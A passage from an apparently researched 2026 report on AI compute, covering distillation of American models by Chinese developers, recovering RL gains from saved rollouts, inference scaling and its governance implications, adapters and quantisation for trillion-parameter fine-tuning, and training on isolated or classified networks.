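Large companies also use distillation to combine the results of several RL runs. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teachers for its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each teacher had its own training pipeline for one field, and the final model learned from all of them through on-policy distillation. This arrangement allows a developer to train the specialists at different times or on different clusters and combine them only at the end, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing.

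The text from an RL run may be enough for this, without the specialists' weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every rollout from a 1,000-step RL run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then tried to reproduce the improvement in the original model from the saved text.

When the original RL updates were repeated on a new model, its score on a mathematics test fell to almost zero within 100 steps. RL pushes a model away from its unsuccessful attempts. Once the new model differs slightly from the model that generated those attempts, these pushes widen the difference with every step.

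Sheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate all the saved attempts, right and wrong, in their original order. Its scores closely followed those of the original run throughout. The attempts came from a model that was steadily improving, so imitating them was enough to improve as well. When they reversed the order, the score on the mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model went on to imitate earlier and weaker versions.

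Training on a small part of the record worked almost as well as training on all of it. On a set of logic puzzles, the model started 71.9 percentage points behind the version trained with RL. Repeated training on only the last of the 1,000 batches reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and training on all the batches reduced it to 0.3. The last batch held 4,096 attempts, which would take up about 30 megabytes at 2,000 tokens each.

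Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing in RL goes into finding better behaviour, and that copying it afterwards takes much less. They also trained a different model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the saved text. On two mathematics tests, it scored about as well as with conventional distillation from the finished model. On two harder tests, training on the last batch alone gave worse results when the model had many tries at each problem.

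All of these models are tiny by frontier standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, and they worked on short mathematics problems and puzzles. A model with only 360 million parameters needed the last 50 batches to come within a point of the original. Nobody has shown that a few thousand attempts are enough to copy the effects of a run like Beam's, in which the model learned a wide range of long tasks. If that many were enough, a developer would have to guard its saved rollouts as carefully as its weights.

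### The dispute over American models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

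| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, but they cover periods too different to rank the companies. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached almost 80 million in three months. Not all the exchanges became training data. Anthropic says developers also used Claude to answer their customers, clean and grade existing data, and help write their training software. Anthropic competes with all five companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its counts.

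The US government made a broader accusation the same month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It asserts that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. It calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

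DeepSeek's figure covers only chip rent, so the point about the cost is fair. But adding the cost of data would not change how many chips DeepSeek used or for how long.

The advisory's list of teacher models is harder to accept. It names GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train later models in the V3 series, such as V3.2, but the advisory does not distinguish between versions. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details about particular models, but it does not disprove the rest of the accusation.

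Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is common. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published its findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Many of the documents openly describe how American models were used. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 9×10^18 FLOP, or 12 minutes on 32 H100s at 40% utilisation.

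Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI in manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models. The projects it describes mostly involve smaller or specialised models. They show that Chinese developers widely use the outputs of American models, but not how much those outputs contributed to China's best models.

The two sides disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the disagreement would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and no company has published such a test.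 Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not put an exact figure on them, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard method of AI development when they met their American counterparts in Chengdu in July 2026. According to the official, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific promises. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions about the February accusations when Fox News published its article.

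### What 200 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic's counts make it possible to estimate how much computing a student would need to learn from such a collection. Assume 200 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, and a student with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3:

**200 million × 2,000 = 4×10^11 tokens**

**6 × 37 billion × 4×10^11 ≈ 9×10^22 FLOP**

At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, one pass over the text would take 1.5 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, or 12 days on 256. That is less than 3% of the computing used for V3. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $144,000.

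The result depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. Anthropic's report doesn't give an average, and long reasoning answers can run to many thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's FLOP figures imply about 20,000 tokens per example. At that length, the same 200 million exchanges would take 9×10^23 FLOP, about 27% of V3's total. The figure could be lower, because a model working through a long task often receives the earlier conversation again with every request, so many of the tokens are repeats. Developers also discard poor or similar examples, and the student models trained on R1's outputs needed only 800,000 examples.

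The estimate covers only the student's training on the exchanges. Three other costs are much larger or could be:

- The teacher has to write the answers. If it has 370 billion active parameters, ten times as many as the student, processing 4×10^11 tokens takes about 3×10^23 FLOP, more than three times as much as training the student on them. This work runs on the provider's chips, and the provider can spread it over many separate servers.
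- Somebody has to train the teacher. A training run of Grok 4's size takes about 5,600 times as much computing as the student's 9×10^22 FLOP.
- The student has to be pretrained first. For a model like V3, this takes about 37 times as much computing as the distillation.

The student's developer pays for the first of these only through the price of access, and doesn't pay directly for the second. It can avoid the third only by starting from a model that another company has pretrained and released.

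### Can distillation replace a large cluster?

On the evidence so far, distillation cannot replace pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 37 times as many tokens as the 4×10^11 in the example, and according to Anthropic, the developers concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use. All the student models in the experiments above had been pretrained before distillation. Even if the American advisory is right about DeepSeek, the company still needed 2,048 chips for 54 days to pretrain V3. Klein told Fox News that advanced chips still "very much matter", and Reuters concludes that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced computing.

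A developer who starts from an open model does not have to pretrain one. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started from Qwen and could have done the distillation on a few servers. Alibaba needed a large cluster to pretrain Qwen, but the researchers did not need access to it. A rule limiting their access to chips would have to be very strict to stop this kind of work.

Distillation can replace a large part of RL. The Qwen team's student needed a tenth of the chip time that RL would have taken, and Sheng and colleagues' models recovered almost all of the effect of an RL run from a small part of its text. Klein likewise thinks the Chinese developers mainly want the abilities that American companies have produced through RL. On-policy distillation has given some of the largest reductions in compute, but a developer who can see only a closed model's answers normally can't use it. Anthropic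 has also made Claude's written answers less informative by returning a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The experiments with short-answer teachers suggest that training on these summaries should make a student worse, though they tested much smaller models and a different kind of shortening.

A developer that relies on distillation also depends on others for new abilities, because distillation can begin only once a suitable teacher is available. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much reliance on it could hold back original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the student matched its teacher on average and beat it on some tests, but only with RL, which requires some of the computing that distillation was meant to save.

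The amount of computing that distillation saves a follower therefore depends on how frontier developers divide their own between pretraining and post-training. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's chip time, so a competitor who copied the results of that stage would still have needed nearly as much chip time. For Beam, RL may have taken almost 70% of the combined chip time for pretraining and RL. If a student model could learn most of what Beam gained from RL by training on Beam's answers, its developer would need less than half as many chip-hours as Reflection AI did, but would still need a cluster large enough for pretraining.

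## Augmentation and the computing used when a model runs

Unlike distillation, which changes the student model's weights, augmentation improves a finished model's performance without changing its weights, so both developers and customers can do it. It takes little or no training but often increases the computing needed for each answer. The total computing then depends on how many answers are needed.

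### Building an augmentation and using it

The simplest augmentation is a tool. When the model writes a search query or a piece of code, the software around it runs it and adds the result to the text the model is reading. Retrieval is similar, except that the software picks passages from a stored collection without waiting for a request. Agent software runs the model in a loop. It gives the model a goal, then repeatedly carries out the action the model chooses and returns the result, sometimes for days. It also stores notes, because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once.

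Users can also pay for better answers with more tokens. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, or it can make many attempts from which the user picks the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then for *n* attempts:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. The user pays for all 100 attempts and needs a way to recognise a correct one, such as a program that tests code. More attempts don't help with a problem the model never solves.

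The claim that such gains are cheap compared with retraining goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computing *C* reaches a certain score with the augmentation, and a model without it would need training computing *C′* to reach the same score:

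**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

They estimated the one-time cost of any extra training separately from the cost of each use.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on its better benchmarks | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
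| Retrieval from stored text | over 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10× |
| Agent software (LATS) | over 10 | none | about 80× |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |

The one-time computation is also small in absolute terms. Fine-tuning Toolformer to learn when to call its tools took about 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in seven hours.

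The gains are less certain than the costs. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and ran no experiments themselves. Most of the gains are limited to certain tasks. For example, Toolformer did not improve at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues report smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning with newer models.

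Building this kind of reasoning also takes more computing than it used to. In 2023 a user only had to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers now use RL to train models to reason at length. For DeepSeek-R1, this took 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining DeepSeek-V3.

### Better software around the same model

A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the software around a model can matter. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two sets of software, called harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to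 the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
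| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% without any retraining, and the better run was also cheaper, so an augmentation does not always make a task more expensive. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total, presumably because the model did not have to work things out again. With both harnesses, the maximum reasoning setting cost less than no reasoning.

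OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same two settings, retained reasoning and condensed conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). But software explains only part of Astra's result. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's widely quoted score of 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. The difference between those two scores is due to the new model.

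### Spending more on each problem

FrontierMath Erdős tests how well models do when hundreds of dollars can be spent on one question. It consists of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

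One run accidentally allowed a larger budget, which provides some evidence on the effect of spending more. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom leave this solution out of the score. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three.

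They then made further attempts with larger budgets and varying agent software, which brought the total number of problems solved to five. Two of the five were solved in only one attempt in three, and 172 attempts at another 56 problems all failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 under the $300 limit. The numbers are small and the extra attempts were unsystematic, so the results don't establish a rate.

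Elaborate agent software may have contributed little here. Astra could delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that neither feature had improved accuracy on an earlier set of open conjectures.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them with proofs from the more than 700 that OpenAI released that month. The failures in Epoch's trial therefore don't mark the limit of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticizes AI companies for disclosing little about how they obtain such results, which makes it hard to tell whether better models or larger budgets made the difference.

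None of this work needed a large cluster. Astra's successful attempts cost $9 to $22 an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, that would pay for 5 to 11 chips. The real number is probably lower, since OpenAI's prices also have to cover other costs.

### One agent and thirty thousand

The situation is different when many agents run at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds, day and night.

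If each agent cost $15 an hour, as Astra typically did on the Erdős problems, 30,000 of them would cost $450,000 an hour, enough to rent 225,000 chips at $2 an hour each. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic does not pay retail prices for its own model and its agents may spend much of their time waiting for tests to finish. But even a tenth of that number, 22,500 chips, is more than Meta used to pretrain its largest Llama 3.1 model.

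Serving the public has the same effect. If 100 million users each get 20 answers of 500 tokens a day from a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the service generates 10^12 tokens a day. This takes 7.4×10^22 FLOP a day at the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At an assumed utilisation of 10%, the service occupies about 8,700 H100s around the clock, excluding the computing needed to read the users' questions. After 44 days it has used as much computing as V3's pretraining, an amount that a single user would take 12 million years to use.

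*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference computing and predicts that inference's share will grow. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as training. For example, OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between development and serving users, but the development share includes all its experiments as well as the final training runs.

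A service needs chips for as long as people use it, unlike a training run, which ends. An interrupted training run can also resume from a checkpoint, but a service has no equivalent way to catch up later. If the chips stop, customers get no answers and agents stop working. However, an operator who loses half the chips can still serve about half the demand, while the same loss may stop a pretraining run until staff can reorganise it.

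The fleet can be spread across many sites because copies of the model do not need to exchange data while they work. The traffic between sites is mostly text. If each of 30,000 agents exchanged 100 tokens a second with its model, at 4 bytes per token, the combined traffic would be 96 megabits per second, which a good home connection could just about carry. An operator can therefore rent chips in many data centres from several companies, and send the weights to each site once per model.

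### Ord's argument and the reply

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this kind of growth undermines rules based on training computing. He starts from research suggesting that ten times as much inference on a task often improves results as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. His rule of thumb amounts to this:

**effective training computing ≈ training computing × (increase in inference)^0.7**

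A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. If it runs with 10,000 times as much inference, the rule gives it the equivalent of 6×10^26 FLOP of training, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model could then perform like one far above the threshold without being subject to the rules that apply there.

Adding inference to the count would be awkward, because the same weights could then be below the threshold for one user and above it for another, depending on how each used the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computing, which has the same form as Ord's rule and the same difficulty. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference, though he concedes this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

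He also expects governments to find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres, since inference can be spread out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that software can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of a chip's activity, but warns that this may become harder as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

The results from 2026 support Ord only in part. On the Erdős problems, $300 bought GPT-5.6 Sol about twice as many tokens as it bought Astra, but Sol still solved nothing. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning switched off, so longer reasoning could add almost nothing. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time increases. Ord acknowledged such plateaus but thought developers were quickly raising them. He cited OpenAI's o3, which had made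 use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

His scenario also assumed that training would stay near GPT-4's level while inference grew. Grok 4's training took about 25 times as much computing as GPT-4's, so at least one developer has kept scaling up training too. It is unknown how much of Astra's lead over Sol comes from training computing.

The main reply to Ord is that large-scale use still needs many chips, and Ord himself provides much of the argument for this. If a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies at once on the same chips. Someone who stole the weights would still have to pay for inference, and at the scale at which companies use leading models, inference would cost far more than training did.

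How well the reply works depends on how many questions someone wants answered. Suppose a user lets V3 use 5 million tokens on one hard question, 10,000 times the usual 500. That takes 3.7×10^17 FLOP. V3's weights take up 671 GB in an 8-bit format, slightly more than one server with eight H100s can hold. Two such servers could do the work in about four minutes at 10% utilisation, if it can be split into many parallel attempts. A million such questions a day would need about 43,000 H100s.

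A limit on chips can therefore restrict how many people a model serves or how many agents a company runs, even if the chips are scattered, but it does little to restrict someone who needs only a few difficult answers. Davidson and colleagues made the same distinction in 2023, noting that even expensive inference costs a single user very little compared with pretraining.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) looks for ways to supervise inference directly. Cloud companies that rent out training clusters also run models for customers, so they could in principle check identities and keep records for both. Inference is harder to monitor because it consists of a great many small automated requests, and inspecting each one intrudes much more on users' privacy than inspecting a training run. Such a system would not cover people who run open models on their own hardware. Ansari rates twenty possible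 mechanisms and finds none adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the models itself.

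## Running the later stages on small or isolated systems

A user who needs answers to only a few hard questions can run an open model on a couple of servers. Training that model further takes more memory, and doing so at a site without an internet connection also takes preparation. A system's size and its isolation are separate matters. A desktop computer connected to the internet is small but not isolated, while a classified supercomputer can be isolated and still hold thousands of chips. Someone who claims that a stage "can be done offline" may mean that it can run on a small system or that it can run without an internet connection.

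### The memory for a trillion parameters

To run a model, the chips have to hold its weights. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take up 1 TB, which fills 13 chips with 80 GB of memory, or in practice two servers of eight. Ordinary full fine-tuning takes about 16 times as much memory, because the chips also store several other numbers for every weight:

**2 bytes (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (more precise copy of the weight) + 8 (two running averages) = 16 bytes per parameter**

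The total of 16 bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory during training, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) counts 20 bytes because it includes a more precise copy of the gradients. At 16 bytes, training a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB, the memory of 200 chips with 80 GB each, not counting working memory for the text being processed.

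A real system comes close to this figure. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimum of 288 Nvidia A100s with 80 GB each for full RL on Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Of these, 256 are for training and 32 are for generating attempts. The formula accounts for 16.6 TB of the training chips' combined 20.5 TB, which leaves each chip about 15 GB of working memory for texts of only about 4,000 tokens.

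Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has about 270 GB, so 60 of them could hold the same 16 TB. Developers can also move some of the data off the chips. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, fully fine-tunes a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters while keeping the running averages and the precise copy of the weights in the servers' ordinary memory. The 16-bit weights alone still take up 5.6 TB, which takes 21 B300s to hold.

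### Adapters and quantisation

A developer can avoid most of this memory by leaving the original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the training software freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to the original:

**W_new = W + B × A**

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million weights. At rank 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they have about 524,000 weights, less than 1% as many. Only these added weights need gradients and running averages. The two added matrices are called an adapter.

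Quantisation shrinks the frozen weights by rounding them to fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, takes up 591 GB, according to *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. QLoRA, a method that combines a 4-bit model with an adapter, made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one chip, according to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026). Full fine-tuning of that model would need 13 chips with 80 GB each, by the 16-byte formula.

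The table applies the same calculations to a model with about a trillion parameters. The adapter has 32 billion parameters, Jiang's figure for a Kimi K2 model at rank 32. Working memory is additional to the figures in every row.

| What the chips hold | Memory | Chips with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.6 TB | 8 |
| 8-bit weights | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4-bit weights and an adapter in training | 1.1 TB | 14 |
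| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 25 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 TB | 200 |

Several groups have used adapters for RL on very large models. Sphere-AI-Lab's *Orbit* is open software from a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its developers say they used it to run stable RL on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, using a single server with eight Nvidia B200s.

The American company Patronus AI used two such servers for GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, one for training and one for generating attempts. Its paper *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes several problems. The 4-bit weights at first took up about 110 GB on each training chip, more than twice their nominal size. A fault loaded the same part of the adapter onto chips that needed different parts. During RL, the rewards collapsed, and none of the standard remedies helped until the engineers removed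 one term from the training objective. Two servers were enough hardware, but the job also needed people who could diagnose such problems.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes training an adapter for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 64 GB300 chips. Full fine-tuning would need about 45 TB of memory by the formula, or some 150 of those chips. After 12 hours and 60 training steps, the model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, up from 13. The test counted any solution longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so the model may have improved partly by learning to reason more briefly. The run took 768 chip-hours, about one nine-thousandth of the upper estimate for Beam's RL on the same type of chip.

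### What the savings cost

An adapter limits how much training can change a model, which matters most when the model has a lot to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons of LoRA, a common adapter method, with full fine-tuning. Across more than 100 tasks on a small model, LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning. On Llama 2 7B, the gap was wider for code and mathematics. Raising LoRA's rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. Most of these comparisons used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

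RL seems to suit adapters better. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites findings that LoRA does about as well as full training in RL, even at very low ranks. The proposed explanation is that RL gives the model little information to store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so even Beam's 100 million attempts would provide at most 100 million bits, far fewer than an adapter with 32 billion parameters can store.

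*SRPO* (2026) complicates the explanation that adapters do well in RL because there is little to learn. It tests a training method based on on-policy distillation, whose token-by-token scores carry far more information than a single reward. LoRA still reached 97.8% of the score of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, with about a third of the memory. For ordinary large-scale supervised fine-tuning, the paper cites a 13% lag behind full fine-tuning. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that detailed feedback helps an adapter learn.

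A larger adapter can also do more damage to a model's other abilities. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), raising the adapter's rank from 1 to 2 increased the average score on the target tasks by 0.6 points, but the drop in score on an instruction-following test grew from 1.4 points to 3.4.

The evidence on quantisation is more reassuring. LMSYS (2026) ran RL on a 30-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format and in five lower-precision configurations, and the rewards rose almost identically. However, the precision of the generators and the training chips has to match closely, or the two copies of the model begin to behave differently. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that RL on a trillion-parameter model for science used 8-bit numbers to save memory and needed special measures to keep performance from falling. Feng and Bertoncini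 found that 4-bit generators matched their 16-bit training chips about as well as 16-bit generators did. They suspect this is partly because Kimi K3 keeps more than half of its active weights at higher precision, so other models may not do as well.

### A model that fits may still take years

Small systems are slower, but this hardly matters for supervised fine-tuning. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 31 hours to make one pass over DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning examples.

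RL, by contrast, is slow on small systems. R1's reported post-training would take three months on 64 H800s and two years on eight. Eight GB300s, at about 2.3 times the speed, would still need eleven months. Training only adapters does little to shorten this. The software can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic in an update, but the model must still generate just as many attempts.

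Long tasks widen the gap. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports training GLM-5 on programming tasks with 28 H200 servers, or 224 chips at eight per server. Each step used 256 attempts and took just under five minutes. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about three and a half days, which is practical, but generating 100 million attempts would take more than three and a half years.

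### What staff must carry into an isolated site

Staff at an isolated site have to bring in everything the work depends on. The stages differ mainly in what else has to respond during training.

| Stage | What staff carry in, besides software | What has to respond on site |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, examples | Nothing |
| Distillation from saved answers | Student's weights, the answers | Nothing |
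| On-policy distillation | Student's and teacher's weights, questions | The teacher |
| RL on mathematics or self-contained code | Weights, tasks with answers or tests | A grading program, sandboxes |
| RL on web or software tasks | Weights, tasks, copies of websites and code libraries, often a second model | Simulated surroundings, sandboxes, a grader |
| Augmentation | Weights, agent software, a document collection | Tools that work without the internet |

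Most of this material takes up little space. At 2,000 tokens each, 1.5 million examples take up 12 GB, and 200 million saved exchanges with a teacher model take up 1.6 TB. One large hard drive could hold all of it, along with the model weights.

Supervised fine-tuning and distillation from saved answers suit a closed site because the training text is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the student model's outputs. But the developer has to predict what the student will need. If it turns out to be weak at some kind of problem, staff have to collect more answers outside and bring them in. On-policy distillation avoids this but requires the teacher's weights on site.

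In RL, the model's actions determine what happens next, so something on the local system has to respond to each action. A grading program is enough for a mathematics problem. A model learning to use the web may follow any link or fill in any form, so it needs local copies or simulations of websites that respond plausibly. Programming tasks also need local copies of the libraries that the code would normally download.

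Moonshot's work on Kimi K2 shows that developers use simulations even when they have internet access. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a researcher's notes on the model, the training combined a tool simulator, for speed and scale, with sandboxes that executed the code. *Born To Be Agentic* adds that other models played the users and the agents when Moonshot generated its tool-use examples. A closed site could do the same if it had the chips to run these extra models. But a simulator's errors become part of the training, and a model that does well in a simulated shop may fail in a real one.

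The grader can also make training depend on a network connection, which is easy to overlook. In the RL runs described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a second model judged whether answers were correct, and the software aborted the update whenever the judge failed. If the judge ran as a commercial service, training would stop as soon as the connection was lost. Kimi K2 judged its own answers on subjective tasks, so it did not need an outside grader for those.

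Ordinary software causes smaller problems. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* notes that many AI security tools rely on an outside connection to check licences and fetch updates. F5 sells products for air-gapped sites, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. Either way, staff would have to test the whole installation before disconnecting it.

### Frontier models on classified networks

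Governments already run frontier models on closed networks. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. Although isolated, Venado was a large system, then ranked as the 19th fastest supercomputer in the world.

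Anthropic's Claude reached classified military networks through a 2024 agreement with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which provided the secure software and cloud services (Fortune, 2026). After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon decided to phase it out of these networks within six months. Installing a different model is simple, according to a source close to Palantir cited in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others for AI on its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*).

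These are all cases of inference. The public evidence for training on such systems is a plan. The Pentagon has discussed secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, The Decoder reports, citing MIT Technology Review. Until then, models could be used on classified data but not trained on it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* adds that the work would use copies of the models in a data centre cleared for classified projects. The Pentagon intended to test the models with unclassified data first.

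The plan fits what the later stages need. The companies would pretrain the models elsewhere, and staff would carry in a copy of the weights. If the training at the site consists of supervised fine-tuning on military documents, it needs no responses from outside systems. The classified data would also be easier to use at a closed site because they are already there.

### Isolating a whole frontier laboratory

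Some security researchers want to isolate far more than fine-tuning. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for laboratories that want to withstand the most capable state attackers. The March draft would put model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection, though the network may include several sites joined by encrypted links.

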